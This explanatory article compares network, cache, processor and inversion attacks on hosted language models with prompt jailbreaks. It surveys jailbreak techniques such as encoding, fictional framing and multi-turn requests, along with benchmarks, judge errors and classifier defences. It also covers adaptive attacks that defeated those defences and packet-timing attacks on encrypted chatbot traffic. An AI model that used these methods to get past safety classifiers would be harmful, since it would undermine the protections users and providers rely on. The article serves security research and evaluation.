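# Side-channel and inversion attacks on language models compared with prompt jailbreaks

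## How language models are served and what an attacker can observe

A large language model generates text in small units called tokens, computing each one from all the text before it. Most people use a model through a chat window, which sends their text to a data centre where a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model for many customers at once. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service and lists sharing among the features that distinguish it from earlier machine-learning services: one engine processes several customers' requests together, keeps parts of them for reuse and bills by usage.

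The best-known attack on such a service is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model produce output that its safety training should refuse. A jailbreak requires only the text box. Other attacks have little to do with whether the model refuses a request. Someone on the network can measure the encrypted messages, and another customer can time the replies. An attacker who obtains the numbers a model computes can try to reconstruct the text that produced them, and one who can disturb a memory chip can alter the model itself. Which attacks a person could attempt depends mostly on where they are in relation to the service, so this section follows one request through it. Suppose a user in a café asks a chatbot, "My biopsy report mentions atypical cells. Is that serious?"

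### From the café to the provider

The app sends the question over HTTPS, the standard protocol for secure websites, which encrypts it with Transport Layer Security (TLS). TLS hides the words, but an observer can still see when a message was sent, to which server and how long it was. The length is visible because, compression aside, the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant, according to Microsoft's account of its own research on chatbot traffic. People who could record these lengths and times include someone on the same Wi-Fi router, someone elsewhere on the local network and a state agency working at the level of the internet provider.

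TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, lets software pad its messages with filler. According to the manual for GnuTLS, a library that implements TLS, the library's padding function cannot completely hide a message's length, because processing time may still reveal it.

Encryption on the public network ends at the provider's gateway, the program that checks the customer's account, enforces usage limits and records usage for billing. The provider can then read the question in plain text without an attack, as can any reseller that relayed it. The cloud operator, which owns the machines, is often a different company from the model's owner. Whether the operator can read the question depends on protections in the hardware.

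An application usually puts the developer's instructions (the system prompt) before the user's question, and it may add documents it has looked up, such as a stranger's web page. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models receive all of this as one sequence and have no mechanism that enforces boundaries between the parts. Jailbreaks work through the text in that sequence, while most of the other attacks begin at later stages of processing.

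### Tokens, the queue and the cache

The serving engine splits text into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. "Is that serious?" might become four tokens ("Is", " that", " serious" and "?"), each with a number in the model's vocabulary. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source serving engine, handles a request, based on its August 2025 code. The engine gives the request an identifier, records its arrival time, tokenizes the prompt and puts the request in a waiting queue. At every step, a scheduler selects which requests to run. It can add new requests while older ones are still in progress, which is called continuous batching. *LLM-Emu* (2026) notes that the mix of requests in the batch therefore changes from step to step. A customer can measure their own delay, which depends partly on what other customers send at the same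 time.

A second source of timing differences is the *KV cache*. Inside each layer of the model, every token yields three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. *Vesta* (2026) gives the standard formula by which the layer combines them,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of each vector. In words, the layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. That is how the processing of "serious" can draw on "biopsy" a few words earlier. The keys and values of text already processed stay the same, so the engine stores them.

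vLLM keeps them in blocks of 16 tokens by default; a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. The blocks are bulky. In a small model with 16 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 64 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number, one block occupies 2 × 16 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 32,768 bytes in each layer, or half a megabyte in all, for about a dozen words.

When thousands of requests open with the same instructions, *prefix caching* avoids repeated computation by reusing the stored keys and values for that shared text. vLLM computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each full block together with the fingerprint of the block before it, so a match on the hundredth block implies a match on everything up to that point, and changing one word at the very start prevents any block from matching. If an application's instructions run to 1,600 tokens and each user's question to 20, the engine processes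 1,620 tokens for the first request and only 20 for the next.

The saving shortens the *time to first token*, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply. If the service shares its cache between customers, a customer who submits a guess and gets an unusually quick answer has some evidence that somebody recently sent the same text. OpenAI states that it does not share prompt caches between organizations, but its current developer guide describes "cache-hit probing" between users of the same application, in which one user submits candidate prompts and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching content was previously cached. The developer may not need to measure the delay, since the service reports the number of cached tokens for billing. For GPT-5.6 and later models, prefixes shorter than 1,024 tokens do not enter the cache, so short private questions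 have some protection unless long shared material precedes them.

### Inside the processors

The computation has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the KV cache. In *decode*, it produces the reply token by token, and the processors must load the model's weights (its learned parameters) again for each new token. Prefill mainly strains the arithmetic units, while decode mainly strains the memory. Because the two phases slow each other down on a shared machine, some providers run them on separate machines and copy the KV cache across. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes this design. The copying sends the intermediate state of a user's conversation over the internal network, where an insider or intruder might intercept it.

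Every layer also passes on one vector per token position, the *hidden state*. The last layer's hidden state at the final position determines the next token. The model multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token to get the *logits*, one score per token. For example, if the hidden state is $h=(1,2)$ and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (0, 1) for " benign", (1, 0) for " malignant" and (2, −1) for " unclear", the logits are 2, 1 and 0. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) examines a real model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers and whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. This step therefore takes about 263 million multiplications for every token of the reply.

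Running a language model leaves traces that an attacker on or near the machine can sometimes observe. The model first looks up a table row for each token it reads, and different tokens' rows are at different memory addresses. A spying program on the same computer cannot read the model's memory directly, but it may share a processor cache with the model's program (a small, fast store for recently used data, unrelated to the KV cache). By checking which of its own memory accesses are fast, the spying program can sometimes infer which row the model looked up. An attacker close to the device may not need to run software on it. Alhalawani and colleagues held a small magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it ran a language model.

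For the cloud operator, who controls the whole machine, the main obstacle is a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that protects a program's memory even from the operating system. It hides the contents of memory but may still expose the order and location of memory accesses. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, notes that token-by-token generation produces a regular series of accesses that another tenant of the machine may be able to follow. The survey also reports that nobody has systematically studied this leakage for language models inside protected hardware. The lack of published attacks therefore doesn't show that the hardware is secure.

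### Scores, stored vectors and the streamed reply

To choose a token, the engine turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The toy logits 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the engine draws " benign" most of the time. The user receives the drawn token, and some interfaces also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These reveal far more than the token does because they vary with everything in the prompt, including instructions that the user was never meant to see. In the toy case, anyone who has the matrix and the first two logits can read off the hidden state directly. The real model computes 128,256 logits from a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so the full list is highly redundant, and anyone who has it and the matrix can also solve for the hidden state.

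An *embedding* is also a vector, but it represents a whole text and is usually used for search. Suppose a clinic's system assigns the biopsy question the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a leaflet on cell changes (0.8, 0.2) and a notice about parking (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the question's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each document and adding the results gives 0.74 for the leaflet and 0.18 for the notice, so the system fetches the leaflet. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and companies often keep them in a database that another firm operates. That firm may receive only the vectors, not the texts. How well this protects the clinic's texts depends on whether someone can turn the vectors back into text, and Zhou and colleagues cite work that recovers wording close to the original, including from commercial embedding services.

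In the last step, the engine converts each token into text, and the service streams the reply in small pieces so that users don't have to wait for all of it. A network observer can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry these pieces. If each piece travels in its own packet, " malignant" makes a packet three bytes longer than " benign". Packet length alone would not separate " positive" from " negative", which are equally long. But over a reply of several hundred tokens, the sequence of lengths and pauses becomes quite distinctive, and *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses it to recognise the topic of a conversation.

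Sending several tokens at a time obscures their individual lengths but can add a new pattern. In *speculative decoding*, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages arrive in bigger bunches than surprising ones. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of a paper that used these bunches to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Providers have begun to add noise. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes random characters that the service adds by default to streamed messages to even out their sizes.

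### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak works through the meaning of its words. An ordinary user writes a prompt that targets the model's trained behaviour, to get an answer the provider meant to withhold. The attack need not reveal any private data.

A *side channel* is an unintended observable effect of a computation, such as its timing or the size of its messages, that reveals information about the data processed. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) introduced the idea to the study of ciphers. It showed that an eavesdropper who measures how long a computer takes to perform many secret-key operations can work out the entire key, bit by bit, without breaking the cipher's mathematics. The causes Kocher listed for the timing differences include shortcuts that skip unnecessary work and hits in a memory cache. Prefix caching now combines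 these two on a much larger scale.

*Inversion* means working backwards from what a model produces to text that the attacker was not supposed to have. "Model inversion" has two meanings. In the older one, which predates chatbots, the attacker recovers the model's training data. In the newer one, the attacker recovers the prompt behind a particular output or vector. The first affects people whose text ended up in the training data, while the second affects the author of the prompt, and the remedies also differ. To distinguish them, the first can be called *training-data extraction* and the second *prompt inversion*. In *membership inference*, a weaker attack related to extraction, the attacker only determines whether a given text was in the training data.

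In a *fault attack*, the attacker causes errors in hardware or stored data so that a computation behaves differently. The standard example is Rowhammer, which *TFL* (2026) describes as a technique that exploits the physics of memory chips: intensive access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in the rows next to it. Flipping only the first bit of a weight of 5, stored in eight bits as 00000101, changes it to −123. Fault attacks, like side-channel attacks, target the machine instead of the algorithm, but they are not strictly side channels because the attacker changes the computation instead of learning something from it. Published fault attacks can require extensive knowledge and control. *SilentStriker* (2025), for example, assumes an attacker who knows every parameter of the model and can flip chosen bits in its memory.

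The last column of the table could be misread, because an attacker who probes a shared cache also writes prompts. These prompts are guesses at someone else's words, and whether the model would refuse to answer them does not affect the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker observes or touches | What the attacker gains | Crafted prompt needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The text box | Output that safety training should refuse | Yes |
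| Side channel: network | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | The topic, and sometimes the wording, of another person's conversation | No |
| Side channel: shared cache | Response times of the attacker's own requests | Text that another customer sent | Yes, as a guess |
| Side channel: processor | Memory accesses or electromagnetic emissions | Tokens of a prompt or reply | No |
| Prompt inversion | Logits, hidden states or stored embeddings | The hidden text behind them | Not for stored vectors; sometimes to collect the logits |
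| Training-data extraction | The finished model's outputs | Passages from the training data | Usually |
| Fault attack | Bits in the memory that holds the model | Changed behaviour, such as fluent but wrong answers | No |

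## Prompt jailbreaks and how they are measured

A language model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and further training rewards it for giving helpful answers and declining harmful requests. Refusing is therefore a learned tendency, strong for prompts that resemble the safety training and weaker for other prompts. No part of the model enforces the refusal the way an operating system blocks a program from opening a protected file.

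*Jailbroken* (2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is *competing objectives*. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so an attacker can surround a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions that training has discouraged the model from refusing. The second is *mismatched generalization*, which arises because the original training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training. A model may understand a rare language or a cipher well enough to answer a question in it, even if its safety training contained hardly any refusals in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this reasoning, proposing that a model that resists two disguises separately may fail when one prompt uses both.

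*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest classification of the attacks, sorting 272 studies of prompt security in a collection last updated in May 2026. Many attacks rewrite the request by encoding or translating it, replacing revealing words with synonyms, splitting it into innocuous pieces, or presenting it as fiction or academic work. Others automate the search for a successful prompt, using a program or a second language model to revise it in response to the target's replies. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which each message looks acceptable. An attacker who has the model's weights can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the prompt would alter the output. *SoK* also includes retraining or editing the weights, but these attacks fall outside the definition of a jailbreak used here because they change the model itself.

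### Four lists of forbidden requests

To measure a jailbreak, researchers need a fixed list of requests that a model ought to refuse and a judge, human or automated, that decides whether each reply counts as a success. In the simplest case, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(q_i,y_i),$$

where $q_i$ is a request on the list, $y_i$ is the model's reply to the jailbreak version of it, and $J$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts 35 replies out of 100, the rate is 35%.

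AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has two parts: harmful strings that an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and harmful instructions that it must make the model follow. For the instructions, researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. The 2023 paper's attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on some small open models and about 2% of the time on Claude 2. AdvBench's flaws include repetition. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of its 520 prompts request bomb-making instructions.

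*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups by early 2024. It offers a standard set of 510 behaviours to replace them: 200 ordinary harmful requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage and 110 that refer to an image. The passages and images make requests more specific, so a search engine is less likely to satisfy them. A classifier trained for the purpose judges most replies. The benchmark fixes the length of replies at 512 tokens, because length alone could change attack success rates by up to 30% under the older phrase-based scoring. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and no attack or defence worked uniformly well.

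*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that misused donations. These pairs show when a defence scores well by also refusing harmless requests on the same topics. The paper also publishes the jailbreak prompts and replies, which many earlier papers had withheld, so that others can check the results.

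StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, measures whether the answer would be any use to the attacker. Its 313 requests cover six categories that the major providers all prohibit, and they have factual answers that a grader can check. A language model grades each reply:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5 and rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and earns 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A reply that agrees to help but provides no information scores 0.

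That last kind of reply was common. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Neither test gave the model a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to produce the worst answers, which suggests that many early success rates included a good deal of nonsense. Still, some attacks kept the answers useful. An attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best reply to each request would have achieved an average score of at least 0.95 on each of three safety-trained models.

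### How one attack gets several success rates

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. The table gives the rates for three of the attacks, averaged over the models.

| Attack | Search for refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions |
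|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The attacks rank in opposite orders in the first and last columns. Translation does well in the first column because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase without answering the question. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one model, 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. The last column may also be wrong, since nobody in this study checked its grader against human judgments.

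A judge's known errors show how large the distortion can be. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 replies. The phrase search agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and the best language-model judge 90.7%. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how judges mislead comparisons. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 20 requests out of 100. With the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured, the phrase search would report about 70 successes (0.909 × 20 + 0.642 × 80), and the better judge about 28 (0.945 × 20 + 0.116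 × 80). Even the better judge overstates the attack by almost half.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each independent attempt has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance becomes about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one method scored 89% by taking the best of 392 replies per request, while the other scored 31% with a single reply.

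They also ran a control that jailbreak papers rarely include. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge accepted at least one reply. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. Some of these supposedly forbidden requests were mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is less alarming than it looks. Even so, the small gap between the two rates means the jailbreak prompt could have made little difference. A real attacker can also generate many replies, so a best-of-50 rate describes a real risk, but it is comparable only with other best-of-50 rates.

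Researchers can also choose an attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only the best settings and proposes publishing how far their success rate differs from the average.

Low rates can also mislead. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, in 1,662 compatible combinations, including runs without an attack or a defence. Attacks produced new harmful answers at similar rates on models reached through an online interface (20.4%) and on smaller models run locally (21.2%). But in 20.3% of cases on the local models, the model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the version the attack had rewritten. This happened in 4.2% of cases on the online models. Some of the local models seem not to have understood the disguised request, so their failure to give a harmful answer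 is weak evidence that they are safe.

Something similar may explain an odd result in the newest shared test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 attacks on eight open-weight models, with each request sent both plainly and in disguise. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies. They may have missed the meaning of the disguised requests, or recognised the disguise and refused because of it. The automated judges also tended to label safe replies unsafe.

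### Defences and their tests

Developers now add safeguards around the model instead of relying only on its trained refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, in which one classifier screens the user's input and another screens the reply as the model generates it. Both are trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about harmful and permissible content. The output classifier catches many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier checks for attempts to evade the output classifier.

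In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presented the second generation, which judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it, since a reply may look harmless in isolation. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computation. This cut computation fortyfold against a baseline that used the more demanding classifier throughout, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The system then faced more than 1,700 hours of *red-teaming* (authorised attempts to break it), including a programme that rewarded successful attacks. Nobody obtained answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an undefended model would give. This is a demanding definition of a break, since an attacker may want an answer to only one question.

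How much such a test proves depends on what the attackers know. Chao and colleagues call for *adaptive* attacks, which are tailored to the defence, because attacks designed for an unprotected model give only a lower bound on the worst case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads. The Anthropic classifiers had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with one fully successful attack. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated attack that defeated them while observing only whether the system blocked each input.

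A defence can also make the model less useful. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a simple output filter substantially reduced harmful replies but worsened answers to ordinary open-ended questions. A detector that examines gradients lowered the attack success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and another defence appeared to help or hurt depending on the judge.

Government tests roughly indicate that jailbreaking is getting harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that in UK AISI's 2024 tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when testers repeated the same attacks five times. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 instead measured the expert effort needed to find a jailbreak, and found a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*,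 institute researcher Davies (2025) said the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. UK AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Protection varied widely even within one model, where a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other harmful content about 10 minutes. More capable models were barely more resistant (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment.

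The differences between companies were still large in 2026. On 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. According to the accompanying report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had numerous *universal* jailbreaks, which worked on over 75% of requests in at least one domain. The testers found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in testing estimated to cost up to $14,000. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in the earlier Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in every other domain.

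Failing to find a jailbreak doesn't show that none exists, as Claude Fable 5 illustrates. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, Amazon researchers jailbroke it shortly after launch, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic restored the model with an updated classifier, which it claims blocks that specific exploit in over 99% of cases.

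No defence has been proven to stop jailbreaks in general. An attacker can choose any sequence of tokens of any length, so tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Hong and colleagues list one certifiable method, *erase-and-check*, which deletes parts of a prompt and inspects what remains. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration it assumes.

There is also no easy way to make published rates comparable. JailbreakBench releases its attack prompts so that anyone can repeat a test, while Maple and colleagues withhold theirs from the public, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from tuning models to the benchmark. Providers can also change commercial models after a test, so Hong and colleagues treat each result on a hosted model as a measurement of that service on a particular date.

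## Reading encrypted chatbot traffic from packet sizes and timing

Trained refusals and classifiers act on the text that enters and leaves a model, so they can't stop someone in a café from recording the encrypted packets a chatbot sends to another customer's phone. Since 2024, researchers have used such recordings to recognise the topic of a conversation and sometimes to recover the wording of a reply. It is much less certain how well this would work outside a laboratory, because most tests gave the attacker a short list of possible answers.

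### From packet sizes to token lengths

*Whisper Leak* explains that TLS reveals message length because its ciphers typically combine each byte of text with one random-looking byte, making the encrypted message longer than the text by only a small constant. If a service sent each reply in one piece, an eavesdropper would learn only its total length, which many other replies share. With streaming, the service encrypts each token or small group of tokens separately, so the eavesdropper learns the length of each piece.

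*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sentence "I need more details about your rash." The first row below gives the length of each token, counting the space before each word. The other rows assume that every message also carries 200 bytes of fixed data. Some services sent one new token in each message, while others, including ChatGPT's website at the time, sent the whole reply so far.

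| | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token length | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Message size, new token only | 201 | 205 | 205 | 208 | 206 | 205 | 205 | 201 |
| Message size, whole reply so far | 201 | 206 | 211 | 219 | 225 | 230 | 235 | 236 |

In the first case, the attacker subtracts 200 from each packet size. In the second, they subtract each packet size from the next. Anyone can find the fixed part of the size by opening an account and inspecting their own traffic.

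Either way, the attacker gets the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. "I have seen nothing about your case." also has these lengths. Weiss and colleagues estimate that even a simple sentence like "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. The lengths rule out most sentences, but the attacker needs another way to choose among the rest.

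### Reconstructing replies

Weiss and colleagues treated the problem as translating sequences of token lengths into English. Their program first splits the sequence into segments at tokens of length one, which are almost always punctuation marks because even the word "a" normally includes a leading space. Two language models trained for the purpose then reconstruct the text. One predicts the first segment from its token lengths alone. The other predicts each later segment from its token lengths and the predicted text of the previous segment, so a sentence about itch cream makes another one about itch cream more likely. The models generate several candidates for each segment, and the program keeps the one to which they assign the highest probability.

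The attack depends heavily on chatbots reusing the same phrases. Many replies open with stock wording such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", and the researchers trained their models on a public collection of GPT-4 replies. When they trained on ordinary web text instead, the success rate for opening segments fell from about 55% to 5%. Weiss and colleagues also point out that refusals are formulaic and tend to name the thing refused. If a chatbot refuses a request about phishing, an eavesdropper may therefore learn what the user asked for.

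The paper's abstract reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%, but it omits that these rates apply only to the first segment of each reply. The results for whole replies are much lower. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) quotes the reconstruction rate as around 27%.

| Result on 10,000 GPT-4 replies | First segment | Whole reply |
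|---|---|---|
| Related topic (similarity above 0.5) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Very close in meaning (similarity above 0.9) | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

Similarity here means the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the true and guessed texts, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. In one guess that counted as a success, the attack produced "sleep patterns" where the chatbot had written that alcohol can harm "liver function". The guess identified the general subject but missed the medical problem, which is the part a patient would most want to keep private.

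Those rates come from clean lists of token lengths. On captured traffic, the attack succeeded on 18% to 53% of first segments, depending on the service and the time of day. The lowest rate was for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Models trained only on GPT-4's replies still had a success rate of 30% to 41% against Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers also listed products from Anthropic, Notion and Cloudflare as vulnerable, but not Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot.

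### Timing and speculative decoding

Even if token lengths were hidden, an eavesdropper could still observe the pauses between tokens. These pauses vary with the text because of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. The large model can check perhaps five tokens in one pass, in about the time it takes to produce one. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own, and the small model resumes drafting from there.

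Suppose the small model needs 5 milliseconds per token and the large one needs 50 milliseconds per pass. A round in which the small model drafts five tokens and the large model checks them in one pass takes 75 milliseconds. If the large model accepts all five, the average is 15 milliseconds per token. If it rejects the first, the round yields only one token in 75 milliseconds. Counting from 1 to 50 is fast because the small model can predict the next number, but a list of random numbers is slower because it can't.

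In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used this difference to build an attack. They sent prompts to a model many times, recorded the gaps between packets and trained a classifier on them. On open-source systems with five different speed-up methods, the classifier distinguished ordered numbers from random ones almost perfectly. It also distinguished simulated medical conversations from programming ones with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after eight follow-up messages.

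Commercial models were becoming more exposed to timing attacks as they became faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones. Claude 3 Opus at first seemed resistant. The attack was right only 60% of the time because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which obscured their individual timing. But each token added about 150 bytes of formatting, so packet size revealed how many tokens were inside. After correcting for this, Carlini and Nasr distinguished their two test prompts every time.

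The more realistic test, on ChatGPT's public website, produced weaker results. From a single reply, the classifier told medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the reply's language, out of ten, about 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An attack may also stop working when the provider changes its servers. Over a month, accuracy stayed high on Claude, declined gradually on GPT-4 Turbo, and suddenly dropped to the level of guessing on GPT-3.5.

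Carlini and Nasr also considered an attacker who can add text to someone's prompt but cannot see the reply, such as a company whose app passes its users' questions to another firm's model. If this attacker could read the reply, an ordinary jailbreak might extract a secret from the prompt. Without the reply, they can add a yes-or-no question and time the answer. For a secret number, timing the answer to "Is the first digit in the number X?" revealed whether a guess was right only 56.2% of the time. Automated rephrasing found a more awkward wording that worked 97.2% of the time. The small model always answered "no" to this version, while the large model usually answered correctly. When the large model answered "yes", it rejected the small model's draft, which caused a measurable delay. The researchers also tried the gradient-based search used to write jailbreaks in the 2023 paper that introduced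 AdvBench. It found no text that worked across many possible secrets, although the rephrased question shows that such a text exists.

Network congestion disturbs the timing of packets but not their size. Wei and colleagues therefore measured speculative decoding through packet sizes, since an accepted draft produces a larger packet than a rejected one. For a hypothetical medical chatbot that answers 50 known questions, they recorded each answer up to 30 times and trained a classifier on the patterns. At a temperature of 0.3, which gives replies fairly little randomness, the classifier identified the question with 77.6% to 100% accuracy across four versions of speculative decoding. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest at both temperatures for EAGLE, the version they tested on a remote vLLM server, which makes it the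 closest of the four to a commercial service.

An attacker would rarely know the exact questions. When Wei and colleagues trained their attack on questions about common diseases and tested it on other people's wording, accuracy in recovering the disease or symptom fell to between 20% and 40%. That is well above the 2% to 6% expected from guessing, but most of the attacker's inferences would still be wrong. Padding every token to the same length wouldn't stop the attack, because the number of tokens in each packet would still vary.

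### Recognising one topic

*Whisper Leak* describes an attacker who tries to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from a large volume of other traffic, without reconstructing any text. This narrower goal may suit surveillance better. The researchers wrote 100 variants of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added random extra spaces to the prompts, which kept stored results from affecting the timing. They trained three types of classifier on packet sizes and timing, holding out 20 of the 100 variants for testing.

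The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUPRC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is 100% when every conversation about the topic scores above every other conversation, and random scores would give roughly 50% on this mix.

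According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but its table shows 12, with one more at 98.0%. The count of 17 is correct for a threshold of 97%. By either count, the leak was widespread, and it affected models from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of these results came from packet sizes alone.

Three Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%, and two Amazon Nova models scored 71.2% and 77.5%. Google's service sent an estimated 18 to 56 tokens at a time, which removes much of the detail in packet sizes and timing. Grouping tokens doesn't explain Nova's scores, because Nova sent only one or two at a time, and Alibaba's Qwen models reached 99% despite sending about four. Some other property of the services must also affect the scores, but the paper doesn't identify it.

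### How much 100% precision proves

The most alarming claim in *Whisper Leak* concerns rare targets. For 17 models, it reports that an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with 100% precision, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on that topic. Nobody ran a test with that ratio. The figures are projections from a test set in which targets were common. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags), then

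$$\text{precision}=\frac{r}{r+10{,}000f}.$$

If a classifier raises no false alarms in the test, its measured $f$ is zero and the formula gives 100%, even at a million to one. The significance of that result depends on how many unrelated conversations the test included.

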